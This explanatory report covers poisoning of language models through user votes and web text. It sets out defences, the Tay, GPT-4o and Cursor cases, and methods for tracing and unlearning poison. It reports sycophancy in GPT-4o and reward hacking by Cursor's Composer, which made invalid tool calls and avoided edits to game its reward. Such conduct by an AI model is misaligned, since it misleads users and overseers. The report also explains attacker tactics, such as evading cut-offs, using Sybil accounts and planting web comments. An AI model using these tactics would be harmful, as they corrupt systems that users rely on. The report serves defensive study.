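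**Noise-tolerant losses.** Fu and colleagues compared five losses on one 7-billion-parameter model. The attack lowered the targeted quality by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels. The smallest drop, 22.7 points, came with a loss called IPO, but models trained with IPO also departed more from normal behaviour when the trigger was absent. rDPO probably helped so little because it is designed for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, while an attacker's false labels all favour the same outcome.

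KTO has some built-in tolerance of noise. An example loses influence once its *r* is far above or below z_0, so a vote that strongly contradicts what the model has learned from other users' votes has little effect on training. On an obscure subject, there may be no other votes to contradict, which may be why this tolerance did not protect the KTO models in *LLM Hypnosis*.

**Removing high-impact comparisons.** The three researchers who analysed label flips later proposed a defence against them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, write that, to their knowledge, it is the first version of DPO built to resist strategic flips as opposed to random errors. It gives each comparison the score

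s = β·‖ψ(x, y_1) − ψ(x, y_2)‖

where y_1 and y_2 are the two answers and ψ is a list of numbers that describes an answer to prompt *x*. In the simplified model the researchers analyse, *s* is exactly how far flipping that comparison's label would move the slope of the loss. It is the same whichever answer won, so the company can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. It then removes the *K* comparisons with the highest scores, where *K* is the largest number of flips it expects. A softer version reduces their weight instead.

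The defence works best when the attacker flips high-scoring comparisons. An attacker who knows the rule could choose comparisons just below the cut-off, where each flip does less damage but is not removed. The company also has to guess *K*, and it loses honest data if there was no attack.

The proof gives a limit of the form Δ/μ on how far the flips can move the weights. The term Δ covers the surviving flips and the honest data that the company removed. The term μ reflects how firmly the remaining comparisons hold the weights in place in the direction where their hold is weakest. If few people vote on some subject, μ will be small, so the guarantee is weakest for the subjects that a seller of an obscure product would attack. The main analysis covers simplified models, with only preliminary tests on small neural networks. The method also requires comparisons rather than single votes.

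**Several reward models.** *SAFER* describes three methods for cleaning up preference data (COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM) as relying on rules of thumb or on several models together. A developer could use several reward models by dividing the accounts into five groups, training a model on each group's votes, and taking the median score for each answer. An attacker with one account would then affect only one of the five models, but the median would not help against an attacker with accounts in three groups. Votes from honest enthusiasts for an unusual material could also have no effect, because the other groups had never voted on it.

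**Limits per account.** None of these studies measured the effect of capping each account's votes, although a cap is the most direct defence against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. With a cap of ten votes per training round, a Sybil attacker would need 20 accounts to supply the 200 poisoned examples, or 500 accounts for the run with 5,000. If chatbot accounts cost $3 a month, as Selvam and colleagues estimated for accounts on X, the attack would cost $60 or $1,500 a month. A cap would therefore stop a lone user, but a company could afford to get around it.

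**Rewards from automatic checks.** *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that votes cannot poison training that doesn't use them. A method called GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and can score them with a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. Users cannot change that score. Such rules suit mathematics and code much better than advice about sealant, and they cover only what they examine. For example, the insecure code in *LLM Hypnosis* would pass a test that checked only whether it fetched the right data.

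## Learning from users in Tay, GPT-4o and Cursor

The experiments on poisoned votes used research models, so most evidence about deployed products comes from what companies have published about their own systems. The most useful accounts are about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the code editor Cursor.

### What Tay copied and what it may have learned

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. It took the bot offline about 16 hours later, after Tay had posted a stream of racist and abusive messages. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Microsoft reactivated Tay a week later and quickly withdrew it again. The public evidence from Tay that users can poison a model is weak, although people often cite the case as proof.

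Much of Tay's offensive text required no learning. A reporter for The Verge searched through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the worst were copies (*Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole*, 2016). A user wrote "repeat after me" and Tay posted whatever came next, which a program can do without any change to its weights.

Copying users' words doesn't explain all of Tay's tweets. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay also called feminism a cancer in one tweet and said it loved feminism in another. The Verge took such tweets as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse users sent it.

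Other explanations are possible. Microsoft had built Tay from public data, which may already have contained similar text. Some users also goaded Tay with leading questions about race and politics, which may have shaped its replies more than any earlier conversation did. Even if Tay reused what people had told it, its weights may not have changed. According to Neff and Nagy, Tay could search stored conversations and rank possible answers, so abusive messages might have been added to that store instead.

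Settling this would require Tay's answers to the same neutral questions from before and after the abuse, or Microsoft's records of what it updated. Neither appears to be public.

Microsoft's own account doesn't settle whether attackers poisoned Tay's training. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), published two days after the launch, blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability. It doesn't name the vulnerability or say that Tay learned anything from the attackers. An open copying command would fit that description at least as well as poisoned training. Microsoft came closer to admitting poisoning in an earlier statement to the press, which said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" and that these reflected how some people were talking to Tay.

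Later accounts are more definite but offer no better evidence. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, states as fact that attackers used the copying command to skew Tay's dataset, and that Tay then repeated abuse unprompted to innocent users. A later Microsoft engineering post calls Tay "an early example of data poisoning", but the only method it describes is the copying command. Tay may well have learned some abuse from its users, but they could certainly make it post abuse without teaching it anything.

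The Tay episode is better evidence about testing. Microsoft had filtered Tay's output, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot. It also had a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, with some 40 million users in China. Microsoft said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience. Testers with that aim have little reason to try the attacks that hostile users would.

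### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o's reward

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. There was no attacker, and as far as anyone knows, the users whose ratings went into the training were sincere.

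According to OpenAI's second report, the April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the weighted reward signals used in training. During this training, the model writes new answers that no user has voted on, so OpenAI presumably used past votes to train something that predicts how users would vote, although neither report explains this step.

Adding a signal can change which answer wins even if every signal works as intended. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the reward signals score two possible answers like this:

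| Answer | Main signal | Vote signal | Total with 40% of the weight on votes | Total with 50% on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Training favours the frank answer until votes have about 43% of the weight, and the flattering answer beyond that. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights, but OpenAI describes a similar effect. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

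It is uncertain how much of the shift came from votes. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed, with the votes "likely amplifying" the shift. It has not published results for a version trained without the vote signal, which would show the votes' effect directly. In its first report, OpenAI said more bluntly that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". The two reports also differ on what was new. The first describes votes as a normal part of training, so OpenAI may already have been using them in some other way.

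### A release that passed its tests

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of votes as the training.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

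The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and several were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to its good metrics than to these vague impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm, since it didn't require new weights. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty model for up to five days, even though its fault showed up in conversations on many subjects.

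Defences against fake votes would not have helped, because the accounts belonged to real people. A median or a trimmed mean would probably have kept the preference for flattery, because so many voters shared it. OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from accurate data, as Google had with Weckert's handcart of phones. ChatGPT's users correctly reported that they liked an answer, and OpenAI used those reports in training as evidence that the answer was good.

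The GPT-4o case shows that user votes can contribute to a visible change in a commercial model. It doesn't show that a few hostile accounts could do the same, since the preference for flattery came from a very large number of people.

OpenAI promised several changes afterwards, including a test for sycophancy and more weight on long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. This is the most useful change against poisoning, because favourable user votes would no longer be enough to get a model released. OpenAI also planned an early testing phase for volunteers, which would bring in more opinions, but an attacker could volunteer too.

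### One acceptance for three rejections

Cursor uses its customers' reactions far more often than OpenAI did. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on whether people accept its suggestions.

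They give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns more by showing the suggestion only if *p* is above 25%. Training estimates how to change the weights θ from

∇J = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a|s)]

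where J is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model suggests, R is the reward, and π_θ(a|s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. In other words, each accepted suggestion becomes more likely and each rejected one less likely, in proportion to the reward.

This estimate is valid only if the current model produced the suggestions, so Cursor must release each new checkpoint to users before it can collect data for the next step. One round takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the model mainly dropped suggestions they would have rejected.

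The 25% threshold makes sense for honest users, because a useful suggestion saves more time than a bad one wastes, but it would also help an attacker. If every honest programmer rejected a certain suggestion, fake accounts would need to accept it only slightly more than once for every three honest rejections to push its acceptance rate above 25%, and training would then reward the model for showing it. On Waze, by contrast, fake cars apparently needed a majority. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size, so the true threshold may differ. An attacker would also have to get the model to make the suggestion.

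### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs, such as editing several files and running commands. Most of its training happens in simulated coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model attempts a task several times in this stage, and training updates its weights according to the quality of the solutions. Customers don't rate those attempts. Cursor added learning from users because it found programmers much harder to simulate than computers.

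In their post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues describe one round of this learning:

1. The editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant declines.
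5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint.

The whole round takes about five hours. Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, with these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no starting rates, number of users or margins of error. Of the three measures, only the delay is independent of what users do. The other two are the kind of user reactions that Cursor also trains on, so the comparison has some of the weakness of OpenAI's user trial. An attacker could also influence them easily by keeping every edit in a project that nobody uses.

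The amount of data in each round offers some protection. An attacker who contributed 200 sessions of 10,000 tokens each would supply 2 million tokens, or 0.1% of a round of two billion. But it is unclear whether such a small share makes poisoning harmless. The speed of the loop probably helps an attacker, who can see within hours whether the new checkpoint has moved in the desired direction and adjust the attack. It also leaves Cursor little time to inspect the data.

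Neither of Cursor's posts on learning from users discusses malicious users. They don't say whether Cursor limits how much one account can contribute, looks for groups of accounts acting together, or gives new accounts less weight, though it may do all of these privately. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5 and may also have changed the loop.

### Broken tool calls and unwritten code

Cursor has been more open about reward hacking, in which a model earns a good reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This can happen without an outsider causing it.

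In the first case, Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. An invalid call could therefore never earn a negative reward, so training came to favour invalid calls on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and Composer succeeds at a hard task one time in five. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures.

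In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer was not penalised for code it never wrote. Training therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question over making a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward stopped the shift away from editing. The editing rate would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

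Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. This argument is plausible for faults that users can see, but weaker when they can't tell that the job has failed, as with the simulated customers in Kongsilp's study who thanked the agent for failures. Cursor noticed the fault in its own second example from a chart of editing rates, and mentions no complaints. Malicious users who want a fault will also reward it instead of objecting.

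The broken calls also illustrate a risk of filtering out poisoned data. Discarding examples changes what the model learns from the rest, even when each discarded example looks worthless.

### What release tests can catch

Testing a model before release works well against an attack that makes it worse at everything. If a model's score on 1,000 questions falls from 80% to 70%, it gets 100 more answers wrong, and the company will almost certainly notice. Cursor's test suite should stop such a checkpoint before any customer uses it.

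A narrow false claim is much harder to find. Suppose poisoning changes the answers to one in every 10,000 questions, all about bathroom sealant. A test of 1,000 questions drawn at random from ordinary use has about a 10% chance of including one of these, and one extra wrong answer would look like random error. A chatbot that answers ten million questions a day would give the false answer about 1,000 times a day. A user trial wouldn't help much either, because people who ask which sealant to buy can't tell that the recommendation is corrupt. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a few hundred poisoned examples left the model's general test score almost unchanged.

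Frequent releases can also let small declines add up. Cursor describes its test as a check that a new version isn't worse than the previous one. If a company tolerates a drop of half a point per release because smaller differences could be noise, twenty releases could lower the score by ten points without failing a test. At Cursor's fastest pace, twenty releases take just over four days. Also comparing each version with a fixed older checkpoint would catch this decline.

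A release every five hours also means up to 33 a week, too many for experts to spend days testing each one. In the GPT-4o case, hands-on testing was the only check that gave any warning. Automated tests are improving but still leave gaps. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that existing benchmarks don't capture qualities such as communication style well, though these qualities matter in practice.

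A company could make its tests more useful by basing some of the questions on the training data. If a few accounts had supplied most of the recent votes on sealant, it could ask the old and new checkpoints about sealant and have an expert review any answers that had changed. This would cost little compared with training. It would still miss a backdoor unless the questions happened to contain the trigger, and an attacker could hide the concentration of votes by spreading them across many accounts.

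### Permission to train on users' data

Companies' data policies determine whose behaviour can affect a model. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, and even then, rating a response can send the company the whole conversation.

Whether Cursor may train on users' data depends on a setting called Privacy Mode. *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the May 2026 version of this rule. If a user turns Privacy Mode off, Cursor may use prompts, code and editor actions to train its models. The version ConductAtlas (2026) captured on 9 September still allowed this. Cursor's separate privacy policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Privacy Policy*, seems stricter. It rules out training on users' inputs or the model's suggestions unless users agree, report the material as feedback, or trigger a security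 review. The two documents are compatible if turning Privacy Mode off counts as agreement.

Under terms that took effect in March 2026, users of Zed, a code editor that competes with Cursor, agree to share a conversation when they rate a response in it, and Zed doesn't store unrated conversations.

These rules protect privacy, but they don't keep out an attacker, who will give permission. They may increase an attacker's influence by reducing the number of honest contributors. If 10,000 people discuss an obscure software library and 1% of them rate an answer, an attacker has to outnumber only about 100 honest ratings. A company with strict privacy rules therefore has more need to limit what each account can contribute, though this isn't a good reason to train on people's data without asking.

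### Whether anyone has poisoned a model with votes

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone deliberately changing a commercial language model through votes. Tay is the most famous candidate, but its users sent messages instead of votes, and nobody has shown that the messages changed its weights. Spammers attacked a feedback signal in Gmail on a large scale, but Google has not published the effect. Votes probably helped change GPT-4o, but no one was trying to corrupt it.

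People have cast false votes in bulk, and votes have helped to change a model, but these two parts of an attack are known to have happened only separately. No public evidence rules out that someone has already combined them. For the public to learn of such an attack, a company would have to notice the change, trace it to particular accounts and then choose to publish an embarrassing finding. OpenAI took days to recognise a fault that affected conversations on every kind of subject, and a preference for one brand of sealant would be much harder to notice.

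Outsiders also have a harder time telling whether poisoning worked than they did with Waze. The Technion students could see their false jam on the map within minutes. Someone who votes on a chatbot's answers can't tell whether the company used those votes, and if the next version does recommend a different sealant, hundreds of other changes could explain it. Even a researcher testing this in good faith would find it hard to measure the result without the company's help, and a successful test would give false answers to real customers.

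## Provenance records and the removal of poisoned updates

A company whose chatbot has started recommending one sealant for every bathroom needs to know which votes caused the change, which accounts cast them and which checkpoints were trained on them. It can find out only if it was keeping records when the votes arrived. The same records let it give untrusted accounts less influence before training and repair the model afterwards.

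### What a useful record contains

For a chatbot that learns from votes, each record needs these fields:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Account | Finding everything else the same source sent |
| Time | Spotting bursts of votes and dating the start of an attack |
| Model version | Checking whether an already poisoned model wrote the answer |
| Prompt and answer | Checking whether the user dictated text that the model repeated |
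| Vote | Seeing which way the contribution pushed the model |
| Checkpoints it entered | Deciding which versions to withdraw |

The list of checkpoints is the easiest part to lose, because votes can affect a chatbot indirectly. If the company trains a reward model on votes and then uses it to score the chatbot's answers, the records must link each vote to a reward model, and each reward model to the checkpoints it helped train. The records need little storage. At 5 kilobytes each, a million of them take up 5 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

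### Limits on accounts and on people

Before training, the company can use an account's history to decide how much its votes should count. Suppose votes from new accounts have a tenth of the normal weight for 90 days. An attacker with 400 new accounts then has the influence of 40 established users, but can get the influence of 400 by waiting three months. On Waze, the Technion students had their fake cars drive around for a few hours to build up a history.

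Reputation is harder to fake if it depends on how accurately an account rates answers instead of how old the account is. The company could occasionally show users an answer that experts had already assessed, and give more weight to accounts that rated it correctly. An attacker could still earn a good reputation by rating answers about wiring and paint honestly, then use it to promote a sealant. Keeping a separate score for each subject would prevent this, but few honest users rate enough answers about sealant to earn a score for that subject.

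A limit on votes per account also works only if accounts are hard to get. Personhood credentials are meant to ensure that 20 accounts require 20 people. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have one without giving their name. In a typical design, the website receives a code that stays the same for that person on that site but is different on every other site. If someone opened a second account, the company would see the same code and could apply one limit to both.

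A credential is evidence that an account belongs to a distinct person, but that person may still be dishonest. A sealant maker with 20 employees could ask all of them to vote for its product, and other people might rent out their credentials. Ignoring everyone without a credential would also silence honest users who can't get one or don't want to. Giving credentialed votes extra weight would be a milder rule but would offer less protection.

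### Strangers' comments on trusted websites

A source's good reputation can be misleading if strangers can add text to it. A newspaper may check its articles carefully, but the same page can carry comments from anyone. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in web text collected for pretraining.

They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use for training, and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on saved copies, replacing existing comments with short questions and answers. The planted text survived conversion of the page to plain text 71.9% of the time. The filters that choose training data then let through 5.5% of the surviving pages. For a page picked at random, the chance of the planted text reaching the training data is therefore

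0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection (0.067%). The comparison makes the attack sound easier than it is, because an attacker would have to comment on every page that had comments to reach 0.13%.

A backdoor would need far fewer pages. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to plant the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient. About 6,300 of those pages would have comment sections, so an attacker who looked for these first might need only that many posts. Moderators and spam filters on real sites would raise that number, but the study did not measure by how much.

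The remedy is to record who wrote each part of a page as well as which site published it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where people can post without logging in. A developer could also compare copies of a page from two different dates and treat new comments as riskier. Website owners can require logins and limit how often people post. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect many sites at once.

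Provenance records can also identify the wrong source when a model learns from its users. A reliable programmer may keep an edit containing code from a stranger's package, and an honest homeowner may paste a seller's product page into a question. The record would then list the honest user's account. To find the real source, the company would also need to record where pasted or retrieved text came from, which it often won't know.

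### From one wrong answer to the poisoned images

Once a model has given a suspicious answer, the company can try to work back to the data that caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for classifiers. Their group included Ben Zhao, who had led the Waze experiments in Texas. The method has five steps:

1. For each training example, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model had to become completely undecided about that example.
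2. Divide the examples into two clusters, so that those with similar changes are together.
3. Make the model forget one cluster by training it to be undecided about those examples while still classifying the rest correctly.
4. Give the altered model the input that led to the wrong answer. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, treat the forgotten cluster as innocent and set it aside.
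5. Repeat with the remaining examples until there are no more innocent clusters to set aside. Whatever remains is the suspected poison.

The test in step 4 is

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

where F is the original model, F⁻ is the altered one, *x* is the input and *y* is the wrong answer. The loss ℓ falls as the model becomes more confident in *y*. In one test on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average loss was 0.09, which corresponds to about 91% confidence. Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered it to 0.02, or 98% confidence, while forgetting the poison raised it to 6.91, or 0.1%.

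Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. In the CIFAR-10 test, about 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. The method found about 4,945 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 others. On one graphics processor, tracing took two minutes for 762 photographs and three and a half hours for 2.6 million.

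Searching for groups was essential because one poisoned image usually has little effect on its own. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, an older technique that estimates the effect of each training example separately. In the CIFAR-10 test, fewer than 69% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found fewer than 69% of the poisoned examples. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images, it had not finished after 15 days on four processors.

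Attackers who knew the method could evade it only slightly, and doing so weakened their attack. In one test, when they made their poison resemble ordinary data, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, but 95.9% of the examples the method flagged were still poisoned. In another test, adding 10,000 decoys lowered that share to 94.1% and the success rate to 21%.

These results are strong, but the method requires a known wrong answer and the complete training data. It also identifies examples, not people, so the company still needs records that connect the examples to accounts. Even if 98.4% of flagged votes are poisoned, the other 16 in every 1,000 are legitimate and could lead to false accusations. An account should not lose its standing over one of them.

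### Tracing answers in language models

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes RepT, a method for language models. For each training example, RepT combines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the change to that state that would make the desired answer more likely. It does the same for a suspicious answer, then ranks the training examples by their similarity to it.

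In a test with 5,000 training examples, 250 of which (5%) carried a backdoor, nearly all of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned. Most older methods did about as well as guessing. RepT also found training examples with false claims about silver or Canada, which made up between 88% and 98% of the 100 examples it ranked highest.

The poisoned examples in these tests were unusually easy to match to the suspicious prompts, because the two shared a trigger or a subject. But in *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker's prompts looked nothing like the ordinary questions whose answers changed, so RepT might rank those prompts much lower.

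RepT, with a small set of added weights to train, took 22 minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters and five hours on one with 70 billion. If the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, a million examples would take about three days on the smaller model and six weeks on the larger one.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search much faster. They processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, though with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Their method uses only the last four blocks of the network to compare the weight changes that training examples would cause with those that harmful answers would cause.

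The test used models that had trained on insecure code and then started giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The method had to rank 6,000 insecure examples above 6,000 similar secure ones. It scored an AUC of 0.865 with a Mistral model and 0.604 with a Qwen model (guessing would score 0.5). Nobody had planted this code to attack a model, so the test doesn't measure how well the method finds deliberate poison.

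Even an AUC of 0.865 is too low to accuse anyone on the basis of one vote. If the method did as well on a million votes, about 135,000 honest ones would rank above a typical poisoned vote. Grouping the scores by account would help. If a tenth of honest votes score above some threshold, an honest account with ten unrelated votes has a one in ten billion chance of all ten scoring above it. But those odds don't apply to a sealant enthusiast, whose votes are all related, and grouping wouldn't help against an attacker who cast a single vote from each of 200 accounts.

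A high attribution score also only estimates what removing the example would do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such estimates only weakly matched the effect of changing the training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company that wants to ban a contributor should therefore choose its method beforehand and retrain a small model without that contributor's data to see whether the bad answer disappears.

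### Unlearning with a complete list of poison

After finding the poison, a company will want to remove its effect without repeating all the training. Unlearning methods try to alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

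None of the eight methods reliably matched retraining without the poison. The simplest, further training on the clean data, did well against an attack on overall accuracy. In one test, 750 poisoned images had reduced a classifier's accuracy to 81.7%, and further training raised it to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining. But further training usually failed against targeted poisoning. Two other methods reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. On a small language model that judged film reviews, no method removed a backdoor linked to a chosen word.

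Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poison is hard to remove. Poison seems to move the weights further than the same amount of clean data does, so undoing it takes more computation. It also seems to move them in directions that clean data hardly affects. For example, if clean data affects only the first of a model's two weights, and poison has moved the second from 0 to 3, the second will stay at 3 however long the model then trains on clean data. The evidence for both explanations comes from much simpler models than a chatbot.

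Retraining works only if the list of poisoned examples is nearly complete. In experiments that manipulated 1% of the training data, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining did not get rid of the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the remaining poison creates the backdoor again.

Unlearning sometimes works better than retraining when only some of the poison has been identified. One method weakens the weights that matter much more for the known poison than for other data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that this method removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poison was known. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But Pawelczyk and colleagues included the original method among the eight that fell short, so a company can't rely on it against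 an unfamiliar attack. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack, even when all the poison had been identified.

### Finding the poison sixty updates later

The most dependable remedy is to restore a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the poisoned data. OpenAI similarly returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after a faulty update. A rollback also discards any useful training done since the checkpoint, so more is lost the longer a company takes to notice the poisoning.

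Suppose a company updates its chatbot every five hours, using 100,000 votes each time. An attacker contributes 200 votes to update 1, and the company discovers them after update 60, twelve and a half days later. It has three main options:

| Option | Extra training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore checkpoint 0 | None | Removes the poison, but loses what the model learned from about 6 million votes |
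| Restore checkpoint 0 and retrain without the poison | Up to 60 updates' worth | Recovers most of what the model learned, if the list of poison is complete |
| Apply unlearning to checkpoint 60 | 6 updates' worth, at a 10% budget | Keeps most of what the model learned, but may leave the poison |

Restoring checkpoint 0 at once would protect users while the company retrains the model in the background. Records of when each vote entered training can greatly reduce how much training has to be redone. If they show that the earliest poisoned vote entered update 41, the company can go back to checkpoint 40 and lose only 20 updates. Without these records, it has to guess how far back is safe.

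Retraining can't exactly recreate the lost updates. Cursor's method for its Tab feature requires feedback on suggestions from the current model, but the stored votes are on answers from checkpoints the company has just discarded. The company could still learn something from those votes with methods that accept older data, or it could collect new feedback.

Removing the attacker's votes may leave poison that came from honest users. Suppose the corrupted chatbot gave 1,000 false answers about sealant a day, for a total of 12,500 before the company noticed. If users rated 1% of those answers and liked 80% of the ones they rated, they added 100 approvals of the false claim to the attacker's 200. Deleting the attacker's accounts would leave those 100 in the data. If the record of each vote includes the answer and the model version, the company can find and discard all votes on sealant answers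 from the affected checkpoints.

### Whether poison fades as learning continues

Further training on honest data may not be an adequate substitute for removing poisoned updates. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, found that poison can also damage what a model learns later. They trained image classifiers on a series of tasks, each with new categories, without keeping any earlier images. The attacker could alter the images in one task, for example by blurring them, but knew nothing about the model or the other tasks.

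When a model learned all the categories together, blurring some of them did not affect the rest. When it learned them in sequence, the same poison reduced accuracy on categories from both earlier and later tasks. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before each task, checking afterwards for an abnormally large change in the model's internal activity, and restoring the saved weights if the check fails. Their attacker could corrupt an entire task, far more than a few hundred votes among 100,000. A small targeted attack might not change the activity enough to fail the check.

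Backdoors can weaken without disappearing. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, 2026) took coding models that already had a backdoor and trained them first on clean examples and then by reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows how often the trigger still worked in 100 tests at each stage.

| Model size | At the start | After clean examples | After reinforcement learning |
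|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The clean examples accounted for most of the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning made no clear difference. When the attacker had designed the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor to last, it still worked 74% of the time after the clean examples and 76% at the end. That attacker supplied the whole model, so the figures don't directly predict how long poisoned votes would last. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also reports backdoors that survived clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Without the trigger, the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers, so ordinary tests didn't reveal the backdoors.

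Graf and colleagues found that poison without a trigger faded much more. Their planted comments favoured one brand over another, such as Citroen over Renault. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the heaviest dose increased the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points. After further training on clean conversations, only 2.6 points remained. A sealant recommendation may therefore fade faster than a backdoor, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that the lack of a trigger explains the difference.

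An attacker who keeps voting can also replace poison as its effect fades. If each update removes 5% of the poison's remaining effect, about 5% of the original effect (0.95⁶⁰) remains after 60 updates without new poison. But if the attacker adds 2 percentage points at every update, the effect settles at 2/0.05 = 40 percentage points. Blocking the attacker's accounts is therefore necessary even if honest data would eventually remove the old poison.

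### Privacy rules and missing records

The records that help to trace poisoned updates also contain what people asked and thought. Pawelczyk and colleagues name the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act among the laws behind demands to delete personal data from trained models. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that, under strict readings, the right to erasure extends to models trained on a person's data.

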